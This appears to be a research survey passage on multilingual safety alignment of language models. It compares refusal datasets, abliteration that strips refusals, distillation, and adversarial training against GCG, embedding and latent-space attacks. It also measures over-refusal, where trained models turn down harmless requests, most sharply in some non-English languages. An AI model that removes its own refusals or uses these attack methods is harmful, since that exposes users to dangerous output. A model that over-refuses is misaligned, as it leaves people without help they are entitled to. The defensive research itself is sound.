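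Llama-3.1-70B wrote the preferred replies, with instructions to refuse politely and explain why. A version of the same model with refusals removed wrote the rejected replies. Two safety classifiers had to agree that the prompt was harmful and the preferred reply safe, but only one had to mark the rejected reply as unsafe. A researcher then checked 100 machine-translated examples per language. All 1,200 preferred replies were proper refusals, but some rejected replies were not dangerous. In Polish, 96 of the 100 were dangerous, and in German, 57 were. Some pairs therefore teach the model to prefer a refusal over a harmless reply.

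To measure what each pool adds without interference from earlier safety training, the researchers started from 8B and 70B Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed by "abliteration". This technique takes the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a "refusal direction". Deleting that direction from the model's computations makes the model much more likely to comply. The 8B starting point was a community model called NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated. Judging by its name, it may differ from the standard Llama in other ways, so comparisons between the two sizes need some caution.

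Krasnodębska and colleagues ran DPO on four data mixes, each with β = 0.1 and three epochs. They tested every model on 1,400 new harmful prompts in each of the twelve languages. The table gives the mean ASR and the share of replies in the user's language.

| Training mix | Examples | ASR, 8B (%) | ASR, 70B (%) | User's language, 8B (%) | User's language, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.38 | 67.93 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
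| Balanced, all 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.52 | 0.47 | 68.4 | 99.8 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 2.89 | 81.8 | 99.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 5.12 | 68.8 | 100.0 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.01 | 70.6 | 99.9 |

Every mix restored most of the missing refusals. The ordinary instruction-tuned models had an ASR of 10.25% (8B) and 3.01% (70B). On this test, all four 8B models ended up safer than the ordinary 8B model, but the 70B model trained only on English ended up less safe than the ordinary 70B model.

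Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mix gave the lowest ASR at both sizes, but their results show this only for the 70B model. For the 8B model, the balanced mix gave the highest ASR of the four, and English-only training did better. English-only training also did better for the 8B model on RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic language, with an ASR of 0.99% compared with 2.23% after balanced training. On a third test, PolygloToxicityPrompts, the two kinds of training gave almost equal results.

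The paper's conclusion that English-only training is insufficient therefore rests mainly on the 70B model, where the evidence is fairly strong for some languages. After English-only training, its ASR was 19.80% in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% after balanced training. The ASR of the 8B model trained only on English did not exceed 6.16% in any language.

The test prompts are new, but they come from the same process as the training data and share its categories and styles. As with MSafeTemp's test seeds, a low ASR is therefore only weak evidence that the model would resist new forms of attack.

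### More languages or more data?

The balanced mix has twelve times as many examples as the English one, and since each run made three passes over its data, it also involved twelve times as much training. Because the prompts are not translations, the balanced mix probably contains far more distinct requests too. The pool cells in the two mixes differ in *s* as well as *ℓ*, so comparing the mixes cannot isolate the effect of language.

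For the 70B model, the ASR falls steadily as the pool grows, from 5.12% with 2,889 examples to 2.89% with 17,334, 2.01% with 31,779 and 0.47% with 34,668, as expected if quantity were responsible. However, the last drop is large for a pool that grows by only 9%, which suggests that adding English back may itself have helped. The 8B results show no such pattern.

Chance could also have affected the results, as the study reports only one run per mix. The balanced and no-English mixes have the same number of Polish examples, yet the 70B model's ASR in Polish was 0.55% with the balanced mix and 8.25% with the no-English mix. English examples might be unusually helpful in Polish, but ruling out chance would require repeating each run.

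A fairer test would compare 2,889 English examples with 2,889 spread over the twelve languages, or about 240 in each. Another option would be to generate 34,668 English examples and compare them with the balanced mix. Either test would hold the number of examples constant. If no requests were repeated, it would also hold the number of distinct requests constant.

The single-language runs use roughly equal amounts of data, but they measure how well training on one language works across all twelve. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model separately on each language's share of the data and tested each resulting model on all twelve languages. Training on English gave the lowest mean ASR at 2.5%, followed by French at 3.5% and German at 5.8%. The others ranged from about 8% to 21%, with Latvian the highest.

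Training on a language's own examples gave a lower ASR in that language than training on English did for only four of the eleven other languages (German, French, Czech and Slovenian). In Latvian, the ASR was 8.07% after training on Latvian and 6.16% after training on English. The quality of the rejected replies does not seem to explain this, since German had the fewest dangerous rejected replies and still came third overall. A more likely reason is that the model handles English better and so learns more from English examples.

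This weakens the case for replacing English data with data in another language, at least for a small model with strong English. Adding other languages to the English data may still be worthwhile, and a small experiment in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026) gives some support for this. The experiment was a five-week project for a course by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language before it answers.

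Al Sahili fine-tuned this model on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples that include written reasoning. One version used the English originals, a second used translated prompts with the reasoning still in English, and a third used translations of both. The test covered English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi, with Llama 3 as the judge.

| Mean safety rate over five languages | StrongREJECT | JBB |
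|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| English examples | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 0.826 | 0.842 |

English examples alone produced about two thirds of the total improvement on both tests, and translating the prompts accounted for most of the rest. Translating the reasoning added only 0.021 on StrongREJECT and 0.010 on JBB, gains small enough to be noise in a single experiment, although Al Sahili emphasises its value.

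The model trained on translated prompts and reasoning often did better in English too. Al Sahili suggests that seeing the same safety reasoning in several languages may make the model less dependent on particular English phrases. But more training could have the same effect. If each example appeared once in every language, the translated sets would be about five times as large as the English one, and Al Sahili does not report whether the sizes were matched.

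### Refusals in the wrong language

After DPO, the 8B models in RefusEU were safer but less likely to reply in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell from 91.4% to between 68.4% and 81.8%, while the share for the 70B models stayed close to 100%.

The drop also occurred in French, even though the balanced training data included it. The share of French prompts that got a French reply fell from 97.9% to 22.3% after balanced training, but only to 95.1% after English-only training. In Slovak, the share was higher after balanced training (62.5%) than after English-only training (23.4%).

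The DPO loss may help explain this. In RefusEU, both the preferred and rejected replies are in the prompt's language, so comparing them does not reward the model for using that language. If training makes both replies less likely, refusals in English could become more common without penalty. This is only a possible mechanism, and it does not explain why the 70B model was almost unaffected.

The ASR does not show when a model refuses in the wrong language, because such a refusal still counts as safe. The refusal may be useless to the user, particularly if it contains advice for someone at risk of self-harm. Wrong-language refusals also make the 8B results harder to interpret, because a model that switches to English whenever it detects danger can achieve a low ASR in Slovak without having learned to refuse in Slovak.

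The training also affected responses to harmless requests. Scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point for most languages. But Krasnodębska and colleagues also gave each model 50 short writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and had another model rate the results for correctness from 1 to 5. After balanced training, which produced the lowest ASR, the 70B model's mean score fell from 4.34 to 3.82, and its Latvian score fell from 4.04 to 2.58. The researchers did not test for over-refusal, so it is unclear whether refusals account for any of the decline.

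### When training on refusals makes a model less safe

The experiments so far all reduced harmful replies to some degree. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) mostly found increases in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They used distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher model. Their teacher was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of MultiJail's prompts.

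The researchers collected o1-mini's replies to 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a safety dataset in ten languages. They used supervised fine-tuning to train three small open models on these replies, treating every reply as correct. The main runs used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's original weights and training a small number of added ones. The researchers then tested the trained models on MultiJail, which shares only four languages with XSafety: English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4o labelled the replies as safe, unsafe or invalid, and only unsafe replies count towards the rates below.

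| Unsafe replies on MultiJail (%) | Before training | All teacher replies, headline run | All teacher replies, mean of runs | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 |

The study's most striking figure, a rise of 16.6 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B's unsafe rate, comes from a single run. The average rise over five runs was 14.7 points, but the unsafe rate was at least 18.8% in every run. Qwen also became less safe in all five of its runs. Llama's rise in the headline run was probably due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 12.73% for its four runs, but the individual results average 12.37%, just below the starting rate. However, Llama gave more invalid replies after training, so its share of safe replies fell from 77.3% to 73.4%.

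Neither LoRA nor the small size of the models seems to be the main cause. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights gave an unsafe rate of 19.8%. Among larger models, the rate rose from 3.17% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B and from 4.76% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B. It rose by less than one percentage point in Qwen3-14B.

Zhang and colleagues suggest three explanations, which could all apply. The students may have amplified the teacher's occasional unsafe replies. They may also have forgotten some earlier safety training, a common risk when a model trains on a narrow task. Finally, many of the teacher's "safe" replies engaged with the question instead of refusing outright. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini condemned him but also discussed motorways and employment. The fine-tuned Gemma answered the same question with a list of ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including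 anti-Semitism. It had apparently learned from the teacher to engage with the question, but not how to do so safely.

To test the last explanation, the researchers had another model sort the teacher's replies. It classed 57.2% as simple refusals, 33.1% as "boundary" replies that engaged closely with a sensitive topic, and 9.7% as neither. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than the original models. Gemma's unsafe rate still rose, but by only 7 points.

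The content of the replies therefore matters a great deal, although the boundary replies may not have caused all the damage. The filter also removed the replies classed as neither, including any in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request. If o1-mini complied as often on XSafety as on MultiJail, the full training set contained roughly 870 unsafe replies. Removing only the boundary replies, or only the unsafe ones, would show which did more damage.

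Detail is probably not a problem in itself, although the filtered results seem to conflict with Deng and colleagues' advice to write more detailed refusals. RefusEU's refusals also explain why a request is harmful, and they worked well. Unlike the boundary replies, they always decline the request. A developer can therefore explain a refusal at some length, but should check that every reply in the pool declines the request.

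The two studies differ in other ways too, so their results do not show that DPO is safer than supervised fine-tuning. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with models that answered most harmful requests, so almost any training on refusals would have helped. The models in the distillation study already refused most of the prompts, so training could more easily make them worse. They were also tested on prompts from a different source than their training data, which is a harder test than RefusEU's. That study had no English-only student for comparison, so the languages in the pool may have contributed little to the damage.

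After training on all the replies, the three students lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Training on simple refusals alone led to similar losses, from 92.12% to 87.72% for Qwen and from 70.43% to 61.49% for Llama. Unlike the mixtures used by Aakanksha and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, neither training set included general examples to help preserve the models' other abilities.

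## Keeping harmless requests answered and abilities intact

A model trained only on harmful prompts can do well without learning what makes a prompt harmful. If every role play and every Yoruba prompt in the pool should be refused, the model can succeed in training by refusing all role plays and everything in Yoruba. It would then refuse a novelist's harmless role play or a Yoruba speaker's ordinary question. Training can correct this only if the pool also includes harmless prompts with the same framing and language.

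Matched benign prompts fill this gap. Each one puts harmless terms into a harmful prompt's template, which keeps the language and attack form but changes what the user wants. For example, the harmful version of MSafeTemp's bullying template asks for a message encouraging students to join in bullying a classmate. A harmless version could ask for a message encouraging them to join in welcoming a new classmate.

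A toy model helps explain why the pair matters. Suppose a model refuses with probability σ(*f* + *t*), where *f* is the weight for the shared wording, *t* is the weight for the term that differs ("bullying" or "welcoming"), and all weights start at zero. Training on the harmful version alone raises *f* and the weight for "bullying" equally. Once the model refuses the bullying request 98% of the time, *f* + *t* is about 4, so *f* is about 2. The weight for "welcoming" is still zero, so the model refuses the harmless version with probability σ(2), or 88%.

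When training includes both versions, the harmful one pushes *f* up and the harmless one pushes it down by the same amount, so *f* stays at zero. The model can only improve by raising the weight for "bullying" and lowering the weight for "welcoming". A real language model is far more complicated, but the same pressures apply to any feature the two prompts share.

The pair still allows another shortcut, refusing whenever certain words appear. If "bullying" occurs only in prompts that the model should refuse, a teacher who asks how to stop bullying may get a refusal too. A pool therefore also needs harmless prompts that contain alarming words. MSafeTemp's training mix includes some, which a model produced by rewriting short harmful prompts as harmless requests and keeping the sensitive wording where it sounded natural. The researchers also added them because the safety data would otherwise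 have paired short requests beginning with "Write" or "Explain" almost entirely with refusals.

A model can safely answer about nine in ten of MSafeTemp's accepted matched prompts in full. For the rest, a full answer would reveal harmful details, so the training reply helps the user but leaves those details out. The researchers measure over-refusal only on the prompts that a model can safely answer in full.

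### Training on MSafeTemp

*How I Aligned Your Model* trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: two versions of Apertus, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used only part of the harmful pool. The full training mix has about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with answers, and 1.85 million general instruction examples. These were weighted so that refusals made up 10.5% of the training, harmless safety prompts 16.0% and general examples 73.5%. Jailbreak-wrapped prompts with refusals made up 2.0% of the training and those with answers made up 2.5%, so a wrapper alone was a poor guide to whether to refuse.

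The researchers first gave every model one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. Apertus trained on the full mix, while Llama and Olmo trained on a sample of 400,000 examples with the same proportions. The researchers then applied DPO to the fine-tuned model's own replies. They made a preference pair from a harmful prompt only if the model's three sampled replies included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. For harmless prompts, they marked a helpful answer as preferred over a refusal. If the model had not refused on its own, they instructed it to write a refusal for the pair.

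For Apertus, this gave 58,272 pairs, 91% of them from harmless prompts, because the fine-tuned model now rarely gave unsafe answers. The DPO stage therefore mostly taught the model to answer harmless prompts. The researchers also added a loss term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred reply, which should help keep DPO from making both replies less likely.

The table gives results before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after DPO. ASR and over-refusal are averages across languages for the held-out HarmBench prompts.

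| Before → fine-tuning → DPO | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

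After training, the ASR on the held-out WildGuardMix jailbreaks fell from 2.7–15.1% to 0.5–0.8% across all four models. Two other models that judged a sample of replies from Apertus-8B and Llama also found fewer harmful answers after training, though they often disagreed with the main judge about individual replies.

The effects on over-refusal vary much more. Both Apertus models gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. If they had simply become more reluctant to answer, over-refusal would have increased, so they must have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, at least for prompts of this kind. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell by 13.9 points, while its over-refusal rate rose by only 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

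Olmo's rate of harmful answers fell by 18.6 points, but its rate of refusing harmless prompts rose by 17.1 points. This looks much more like a general tendency to refuse, and it occurred almost entirely outside English. Over-refusal stayed at about 10% in English but rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian. The training data included matched harmless prompts in both languages. Perhaps Olmo is too weak in these languages to distinguish the harmful prompts from their harmless versions.

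In Amharic, however, Olmo's ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was a training language, and the trained model refused none of the harmless Amharic prompts. The original model may have seemed safe in Amharic partly because it could not give a usable answer, as happened with Yoruba in other models. The researchers do not test this explanation.

The balance of harmful and harmless terms within each language may also matter. Across the whole dataset, MSafeTemp has about 15 harmful terms for every harmless one in Yoruba, compared with about 7 in English, because fewer harmless Yoruba prompts passed the filters. If the training sample kept these proportions, a prompt being in Yoruba was a stronger sign that the model should refuse than a prompt being in English. After training, over-refusal in Yoruba rose from zero to 27.3% for Apertus-8B and 14.7% for Llama, each model's highest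 rate in any training language. But Amharic has a similar shortage of harmless terms, and over-refusal there stayed below 5% for both models, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

"Refusals" here include hedged and partly helpful replies, which are better for the user than a flat refusal. When the researchers counted only complete refusals, most of the increase after supervised fine-tuning disappeared. However, they checked this on replies from Apertus-8B and Llama, so it is unclear whether it also applies to Olmo, which had by far the largest increase.

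### Are the harmless prompts harmless?

Human raters endorsed only 65% of the "benign" labels, so some of these refusals may have been correct. The raters called 19.0% of the labels incorrect, were unsure about 12.3% and skipped 3.3%. Several objected that a fictional or softened version of a harmful request was still harmful. If 19% of the test prompts really were harmful, a model that refused exactly those would score 19% on over-refusal without making any mistakes.

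This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, including Olmo's 19.8%. The rise from 2.7% is more informative because the researchers used the same test before and after training, but some of it could be correct refusals that Olmo had learned. German is a useful check because its two raters agreed with 79 of 80 labels. Olmo's over-refusal in German still rose from 5.3% to 14.6%, which suggests faulty labels account for only part of the problem. But the raters saw only 20 German prompts labelled benign, so this is not conclusive.

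Training on faulty labels could also teach a model to answer harmful prompts. The risk is smaller than the 19% might suggest, because GPT-OSS-120B checked the training replies as well as the prompts. A cautious answer to a borderline request can be a good training example even if a rater would call the request harmful.

Results on prompts from outside MSafeTemp are mixed. On OR-Bench, an English test of over-refusal, Apertus-8B's refusal rate fell from 82.6% to 34.6% after both training stages, but Llama's rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, even though its over-refusal on MSafeTemp's own matched prompts had barely changed. The researchers' judge classified about 20% of OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so even a perfect model would refuse some of them. Llama may have started refusing the prompts it should refuse, or it may have learned a distinction that works mainly on MSafeTemp's templates. To find out,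 one would need to see which prompts it refuses.

### The loss in mathematics

All four models lost between 7 and 16 points on GSM8K after MSafeTemp training, even though nearly three quarters of that training consisted of general examples, which had seemed a sensible remedy for the GSM8K losses that Zhang and colleagues found. DPO recovered very little of the loss. On MMLU, Apertus-8B finished with the same score it started with, while the other three models lost between 5 and 8 points.

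The researchers suspect that the quality of the general examples is partly to blame. Extra runs on base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, provide some evidence for this. Fine-tuning the base version of Apertus-v1.5 on the safety data alone barely changed its GSM8K accuracy, which went from 67.6% to 66.8%. Adding the general examples reduced it to 58.0%. Safety data alone also did not harm GSM8K accuracy in the base versions of Olmo, Llama and Qwen3.5.

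The older Apertus-8B base model lost about 5 points with or without the general examples. However, these examples raised its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 46.8% to 67.8%, so a developer cannot simply leave them out.

The instruction-tuned models may also have had more ability to lose. Apertus-8B's 51.4% after training is close to its base model's 49.9%, so the new training may have undone most of what the original instruction tuning added. If so, better general data or smaller weight updates might reduce the damage without changing the safety data. The researchers also mention the size of the weight changes as a possible cause but report no run that tests it.

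### Unseen languages and missing controls

The HarmBench test includes 16 languages that are not in the training data, so the researchers could measure how well the training carries over to them. The table gives the mean ASR for translated prompts before training and after both stages.

| ASR (%) | 43 training languages, without English | 16 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
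| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes the gains in unseen languages as close to those in the training languages. This is true for Apertus and Llama. Olmo improved by 21.5 points in the training languages and only 11.8 in the unseen ones, but it had less room to improve in the unseen languages and ended at a similar level in both groups.

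Some of the unseen languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, for example, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Relatedness can't explain all of the improvement, because Apertus's ASR also fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, which has no known relatives. Its results were weakest in Zulu, where the ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and in Hausa, where it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. Without these two, its mean ASR for unseen languages would be about 1.4%, almost the same as for the training languages.

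Averaging the published rates for each language gives a less consistent result for over-refusal. Llama's rate stayed at just under 5% in the training languages but rose from about 4% to 7% in the unseen ones. In Irish, one of the unseen languages, it rose from zero to 14.8%. This might mean that refusals carry over to a new language more easily than the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Olmo's results do not fit that explanation, because its over-refusal rose more in the training languages than in the unseen ones.

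The study has no English-only run with an equal number of examples. This is a serious gap, because English-only training restored most of the missing refusals in RefusEU, and some of MSafeTemp's training prompts are also in English. The low ASR in unseen languages shows that the full mix works there, but English examples alone might have had much of the same effect. A useful control would change only the languages and keep the general examples, the number of seeds and the balance of harmful and harmless prompts the same.

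The study also has no run without the matched harmless prompts, so it can't measure how much they helped. The closest evidence is a comparison on MultiJail with a public RefusEU model, which was built from Llama-3.1-8B and trained on data containing only harmful prompts. It gave almost no harmful answers in any language, while outside English the MSafeTemp version averaged 0.9% and the original Llama 3.3%. The comparison doesn't include over-refusal, so the RefusEU model might have scored this well by refusing far too many harmless requests.

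The researchers also tested the trained models on prompts inside jailbreak wrappers. After both training stages, the attack success rate fell from 31.8% to 0.2% for Apertus-8B, from 22.3% to 1.0% for Olmo and from 24.6% to 0.5% for Llama. Over-refusal on wrapped harmless prompts rose from 5.3% to 8.5% for Apertus-8B, from 10.0% to 21.3% for Olmo and from 8.2% to 10.3% for Llama. These are good results for known attacks, but the training data contained 56,258 wrapped harmful prompts, so the models had already seen this form of attack, though not the specific test requests.

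### When harmless data weaken refusals

Harmless examples used to guard against over-refusal can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, using training data with no harmful prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 ordinary English prompts with answers, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and had the same model translate them into eight other languages, including Portuguese, Hindi and Irish.

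The researchers fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) separately on each language. They used LoRA for one epoch and repeated every run with three random seeds. They tested each model in English and in its training language on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. Native speakers checked the translated test prompts, and an automatic grader decided whether the model complied.

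The largest increase was in Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on harmless Portuguese data. Training the same model on the English version of the data hardly changed its compliance with harmful requests in English. When the researchers trained it on other languages, that English compliance generally fell, so testing only in English would not have revealed the problem.

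The fourfold figure is not typical. Models usually started with lower compliance outside English, and the same increase gives a larger ratio when the starting rate is low. Training on any language except Irish made the smaller Gemma model more compliant, often roughly doubling its compliance rate. Qwen3-0.6B moved towards refusal in every language except Chinese, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become a worse model. For the larger Llama model, training on any of the nine languages raised compliance in English, but only about half of them raised it in the training language.

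General ability did not reliably predict these changes. Scores on a short version of MMLU sometimes rose with compliance and sometimes fell, depending on the model. Hawkins and colleagues used fairly strong LoRA settings, which might have exaggerated the effect, but compliance also shifted when they repeated some runs with weaker settings.

These results are consistent with the low ASRs after MSafeTemp training, because the MSafeTemp mix contained refusals as well as harmless data. But they suggest that adding harmless Portuguese examples to reduce over-refusal could weaken refusals in Portuguese if the mix has too few harmful Portuguese prompts. The right proportion may differ between models. Anyone who later fine-tunes the model on ordinary Portuguese data faces the same risk and would need to repeat the safety tests in both Portuguese and English.

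## Generating attacks during training

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An inner step searches for a change to the prompt that makes the current model fail, and an outer step updates the model to withstand that change. Because each search targets the updated model, training does not run out of failures as it would with a fixed pool of prompts.

The standard objective, as given by Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, is

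min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, *x* is a harmful prompt and *y* is the refusal it should get. The loss L is high when the refusal is unlikely. T(x) is the set of changes δ the attack can make, such as adding a fixed number of tokens to the end of the prompt. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change. The outer minimum is over the weights, which training adjusts to lower this loss, averaged over prompts. Training on a fixed pool is the special case in which T(x) allows no change.

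Attacks on language models usually choose δ to make a particular harmful reply likely, rather than just to prevent a refusal, since a model can also fail to refuse by writing nonsense. The attack and training steps then optimise different losses, so this is no longer strictly a min-max problem, but training still alternates between the two steps.

### Adding languages to the search

To include languages, let Λ be a set of languages, x_ℓ the version of a seed *s* in language ℓ, and y_ℓ a refusal in that language. The objective becomes

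min_θ E_s [ max_{ℓ ∈ Λ} max_{δ ∈ T(x_ℓ)} L(f_θ(x_ℓ + δ), y_ℓ) ].

Training on a fixed multilingual pool minimizes the average loss across languages, whereas this objective minimizes the loss in the worst language. Suppose a seed has a loss of 0.1 in English, 0.3 in Thai and 2.0 in Swahili. The fixed pool gives each language a third of the weight, for an average loss of 0.8. This objective uses only the maximum, 2.0, so the whole update goes to Swahili until another language has a higher loss.

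Choosing the language with the highest refusal loss can select one in which the model is no more vulnerable. The loss is summed over tokens, and models often split Swahili words into more tokens than English ones, so a Swahili refusal can have a higher loss even if the model is just as ready to refuse. The loss will also be high in a language in which the model can only write gibberish, even though the gibberish is harmless. A developer would need to divide the loss by the number of tokens, or choose the language by how often a judge finds harmful answers in it. The search also takes more compute, because ten languages need ten inner searches for each seed unless the developer samples only a few at a time.

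### R2D2 and its pool of attacks

Huang and colleagues hoped to make R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) multilingual. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method together with a benchmark. R2D2's inner step is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that uses the model's own gradients to replace tokens in a prompt until a chosen harmful reply becomes likely. GCG takes about 20 minutes to build one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow to start afresh for every training batch.

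R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and improves them a little at a time. In each iteration, it picks eight at random, runs five steps of GCG on each against the current model, and then updates the model on the results. Every 50 iterations, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Over 500 iterations, each place in the pool is picked about 22 times and receives roughly 110 GCG steps.

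The model update combines three losses:

L_toward = −log π(refusal | x),

L_away = −log(1 − π(harmful reply | x)),

and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations. The "toward" loss makes the refusal more likely and the "away" loss makes the harmful reply less likely, both for the same attacked prompt. If the harmful reply has a probability of 0.5, the away loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.01, and it has almost no further effect.

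R2D2 training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, starting from the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG then succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that R2D2 gave small models little protection against a multi-turn attack.

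Nobody seems to have published a run of R2D2 with multilingual attacks, so the survey's proposal remains untested in its original form. Such a run would need translated refusals as well as translated seeds, because R2D2 trains towards one fixed refusal. If this stayed in English, the toward loss would directly reward English refusals to Greek or Swahili prompts, worsening the wrong-language problem in RefusEU. The pool would also have to grow, since 180 attacks divided among ten languages is only 18 per language.

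### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Most of R2D2's computation goes into searching through text, where each change replaces one whole token with another. But a model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it, and an attack can change these numbers by any small amount. Xhonneux and colleagues call training against such changes continuous adversarial training. The attack adds a vector δᵢ of limited size to each token's embedding. Because these changes are continuous, the attack can use gradients directly to adjust them, and ten steps are enough. One attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with about 2,570 for R2D2.

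The altered embeddings usually correspond to no real text, so a user could never send them. Researchers hope that a model that resists them will also resist real attacks close to them in embedding space. Xhonneux and colleagues tested several small models trained this way and found that they also resisted GCG and two kinds of attack written in ordinary language.

They also used a different away loss, log π(harmful reply | x), which keeps pushing down the probability of the harmful reply even when it is already low. They added a cut-off to stop this loss from dominating. With R2D2's version of the loss, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful, although others have made that version work.

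Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the model. In their version, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add changes to the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate size limit at each layer. The changes affect only the positions of the prompt, not the reply. With y⁺ as the refusal and y⁻ as the harmful answer, the attack minimises

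L_attack = −log π(y⁻ | x, δ) − log(1 − π(y⁺ | x, δ)),

and the model then minimises the same expression with y⁺ and y⁻ swapped:

L_defence = −log π(y⁺ | x, δ) − log(1 − π(y⁻ | x, δ)).

Another loss, computed on harmless conversations without any attack, preserves the model's other behavior. Llama-2 used the ordinary fine-tuning loss on chat data, while Llama-3 used a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty generally preserved performance better.

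Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent attacks with embedding attacks and refusal training. On Llama-2, this used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer processor hours. On Llama-3-8B, refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the attacks cut it to 0.9%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers could still find working jailbreaks by hand.

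Latent attacks might make multilingual data less necessary. If the model's activations for a Swahili request differ from those for its English version by less than the attack's size limit, training on the English request also covers the Swahili one. This is only approximate, because a translation has a different number of tokens and its activations do not line up with the original's. Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence in another experiment, in which they trained Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books and then questioned it in Spanish. Its familiarity score fell from 0.683 to 0.043 without latent attacks and to 0.035 with them, so the forgetting carried over to Spanish about as well without them.

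### MULBERE

In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried latent adversarial training in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, and held out Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese. They started with Llama-2-7B-chat, which already had safety training. For each training language in turn, they ran latent adversarial training with the same settings as Sheshadri and colleagues, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations.

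This procedure searches for the worst change to the activations within each language, but it uses all six languages in turn rather than searching for the one where the model is weakest.

The researchers used Google Translate to translate the harmful prompts, refusals and harmful answers for the adversarial stage. They also took 15,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, but had to translate these with a free model whose output was sometimes nonsense. They therefore trained two multilingual versions, one with the translated conversations and one with the English originals. For a third model, both the adversarial training and the conversations were only in English.

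They tested all the models on 100 direct HarmBench requests per language, translated by the same free model. HarmBench's judge, which its developers validated only in English, scored each set 20 times. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the judge's accuracy in a separate check on replies to harmless requests.

| ASR (%) | Before | English-only training | Multilingual, translated chat | Multilingual, English chat | Judge accuracy (%) |
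|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 76 |
| Spanish | 4.5 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 59 |
| Korean | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Arabic | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25 |
| Swahili | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0 |
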